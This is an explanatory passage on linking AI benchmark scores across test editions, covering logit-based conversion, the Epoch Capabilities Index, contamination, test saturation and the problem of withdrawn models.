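Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, in units called logits. When they are equal, the chance of passing is 50%. The logarithm of the odds, $\ln(P/(1-P))$, converts a pass rate $P$ back to the gap between ability and difficulty.

Suppose three AI models take both an old and a new set of items. The statistical model describes single items, so this example assumes that all items within a set are about equally hard.

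| Model | Old set | New set | Drop in points | Old set (logits) | New set (logits) | Difference (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 20 | 1.39 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| B | 60% | 35% | 25 | 0.41 | −0.62 | 1.02 |
| C | 50% | 27% | 23 | 0.00 | −0.99 | 0.99 |

The drops in percentage points vary, but the difference in logits is always about 1, so the new set is about 1 logit harder. A fourth model scored 70% on the old set, which puts it $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ logits above that set's difficulty. It is therefore 0.15 logits below the difficulty of the new set, and its expected score there is

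$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{0.15}} \approx 0.46$$

So 70% on the old set is equivalent to about 46% on the new one. If a later model takes only the new set and scores 60%, that is equivalent to about 80% on the old set. The later model is therefore better than the one that scored 70% on the old set, even though its raw score is lower.

The conversion can't be more precise than the scores it is based on. With 100 items in each set, the estimated difference of 1 logit has a margin of error of about a third of a logit. A score of 46% on the new set could then correspond to anything from 62% to 77% on the old one, and chance variation in the 46% itself widens that range.

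Contamination is a more serious problem because adding items doesn't fix it. Suppose the two sets are equally hard, but models A, B and C have learned some of the old answers. Their scores would fall on the new set, and linking would adjust scores as if the new set were harder. A later model that scored 46% without any leaked answers would then have its score converted to 70%, so the inflation from the old test would carry over to the new scale.

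### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended this idea from two versions of one test to dozens of different tests. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI keeps up to date. They predict the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

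where $C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. If the slope $\alpha_b$ is 1, this is the Rasch formula, applied to a whole benchmark instead of one item. A higher slope means that scores rise more steeply. A model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty would score 73% with a slope of 1 and 95% with a slope of 3.

They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Few models had scores on the same benchmarks, but enough had scores on several to link the benchmarks together. They left out models with three or fewer scores.

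The index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI explains that new data can slightly change a model's score even if nobody has retested the model. Google DeepMind, whose models are in the index, paid for the original research and some of its staff co-wrote it, but Epoch AI owns the index and publishes its code.

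Linking lets researchers follow progress for longer than any one test lasts. In July 2026, for example, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on GPT-4's record run at the top of the index. Ho and colleagues estimated that the leading models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, just short of the doubling they required to count as an acceleration. Their method also found an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

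The index assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, and some evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared 15 benchmarks and found an average rank correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks in the same category correlated slightly less with each other than with those in other categories, with a median of 0.68 against 0.79. They should have correlated more if abilities such as coding and mathematics were largely separate. The index also predicted METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks did.

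The exceptions follow a pattern, though. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. Burnham found a second dimension in the scores, which he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four dimensions, including one for agentic work and one for scientific knowledge.

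One number is therefore a reasonable summary of general progress but a poor guide for choosing a model for a particular job. A highly specialized model can excel at its speciality and still have a low ECI. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* partly addresses this problem by calculating separate values for fields such as mathematics and software engineering.

The assumption is safer for two editions of the same test if their mix of tasks is similar. If the new edition has more coding and less mathematics, models will gain or lose according to their strengths, and adjusting every score for a single change in difficulty can't correct for that. SPEC has the same problem with processors, so a single conversion formula would mislead buyers.

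### A clean trend or a fresh test

A fixed test gives the clearest trend while it lasts. If one model scores 40% and its successor 60% on the same items under the same conditions, readers can see the improvement without statistics. Weicker kept his changes to Dhrystone small partly so that old results would remain usable. But scores on a fixed test can also rise because later models have learned its answers, or because testers have improved the software around the models, as happened when Epoch AI upgraded its set-up for SWE-bench Verified.

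Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says that AI benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. SPEC could wait nine years to replace its tests because a speed score has no maximum. AI testers have to replace theirs about as often as Dixit once planned to replace SPEC's, or more often.

To continue a trend across versions, a test's maintainers can rerun old models on the new items. The work required depends on the test. LiveBench keeps at most 50 models in its rankings, so a monthly update requires about 10,000 answers, which a program can score. The Remote Labor Index needs up to 140 hours of human evaluation per system, so evaluating 50 systems on new projects would take up to 7,000 hours. SPEC's tests need little human work but a lot of machine time. Full runs of all four 2026 suites took about 100 hours on one example machine, compared with 69 hours for the 2017 suites.

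Testers who can't afford reruns can keep some old items in the new edition. By comparing old and new models' scores on these shared items, they can tell whether models have improved and work out how hard the new items are. Shared items need more protection than the rest because they stay in use longer and have more time to leak. If new models have learned them, the models will seem more capable and the new items harder than they are, so scores converted from the new edition to the old scale will be too high.

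Replacing questions more often also requires more links between versions, and each link adds error. LiveBench changes only a sixth of its questions at a time, so consecutive versions are easy to link, but after about six months none of the original questions remain. If every link had the same margin of error as the example with three models and 100 items, and the errors were independent, five successive links would have a combined margin of error of about 0.8 logits. A converted score of 50% could then represent anything from about 32% to 68%.

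### When old models disappear

Rerunning old models requires access to them. In 1995 SPEC urged its members to test older machines on the new suite, and anyone with a working machine could do so. Many commercial AI models run only on their developers' servers, so once a developer withdraws one, outsiders can't test it on anything new.

Testers also drop models from their benchmarks. Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) records that on 8 July 2026, Google added models such as Claude Fable 5 to its Android coding benchmark and archived others, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT OSS 120B. Google also switched to new testing software that day, so the archived models' old scores may not be comparable with the new ones. Anyone with suitable hardware can still run GPT OSS 120B because OpenAI released its weights, but testing Claude Opus 4.6 again depends on Anthropic continuing to offer it.

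If no model has taken both an old and a new test and the tests share no items, linking them is impossible. In Ho and colleagues' formula, only the difference between capability and difficulty affects a score. Adding one unit to the capability of every new model and to the difficulty of every new test would not change any predicted score. The formula would therefore fit the data equally well whether the new models were much better or much worse than the old ones.

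New models can still take the old test if its items survive, but they may score too high for the results to help link the two tests. Near the top of the scale, small differences in score correspond to large differences in logits. The gap between 98% and 99% is 0.7 logits, about the same as the gap between 50% and 67%. One or two faulty or leaked items could change the estimated difficulty considerably. Models that score near the middle on both tests are the most useful for linking, but these are often older models that developers are about to withdraw.

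Models with public weights are more dependable for linking two editions of a test because nobody can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. But Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers tune these models to benchmarks more aggressively than closed ones. If so, their scores on an old public test would be too high, the new test would look harder than it is, and later models would get too much credit. Linking with a mixture of open and closed models is safer, but testers have to run the closed ones on both editions while they are still available.
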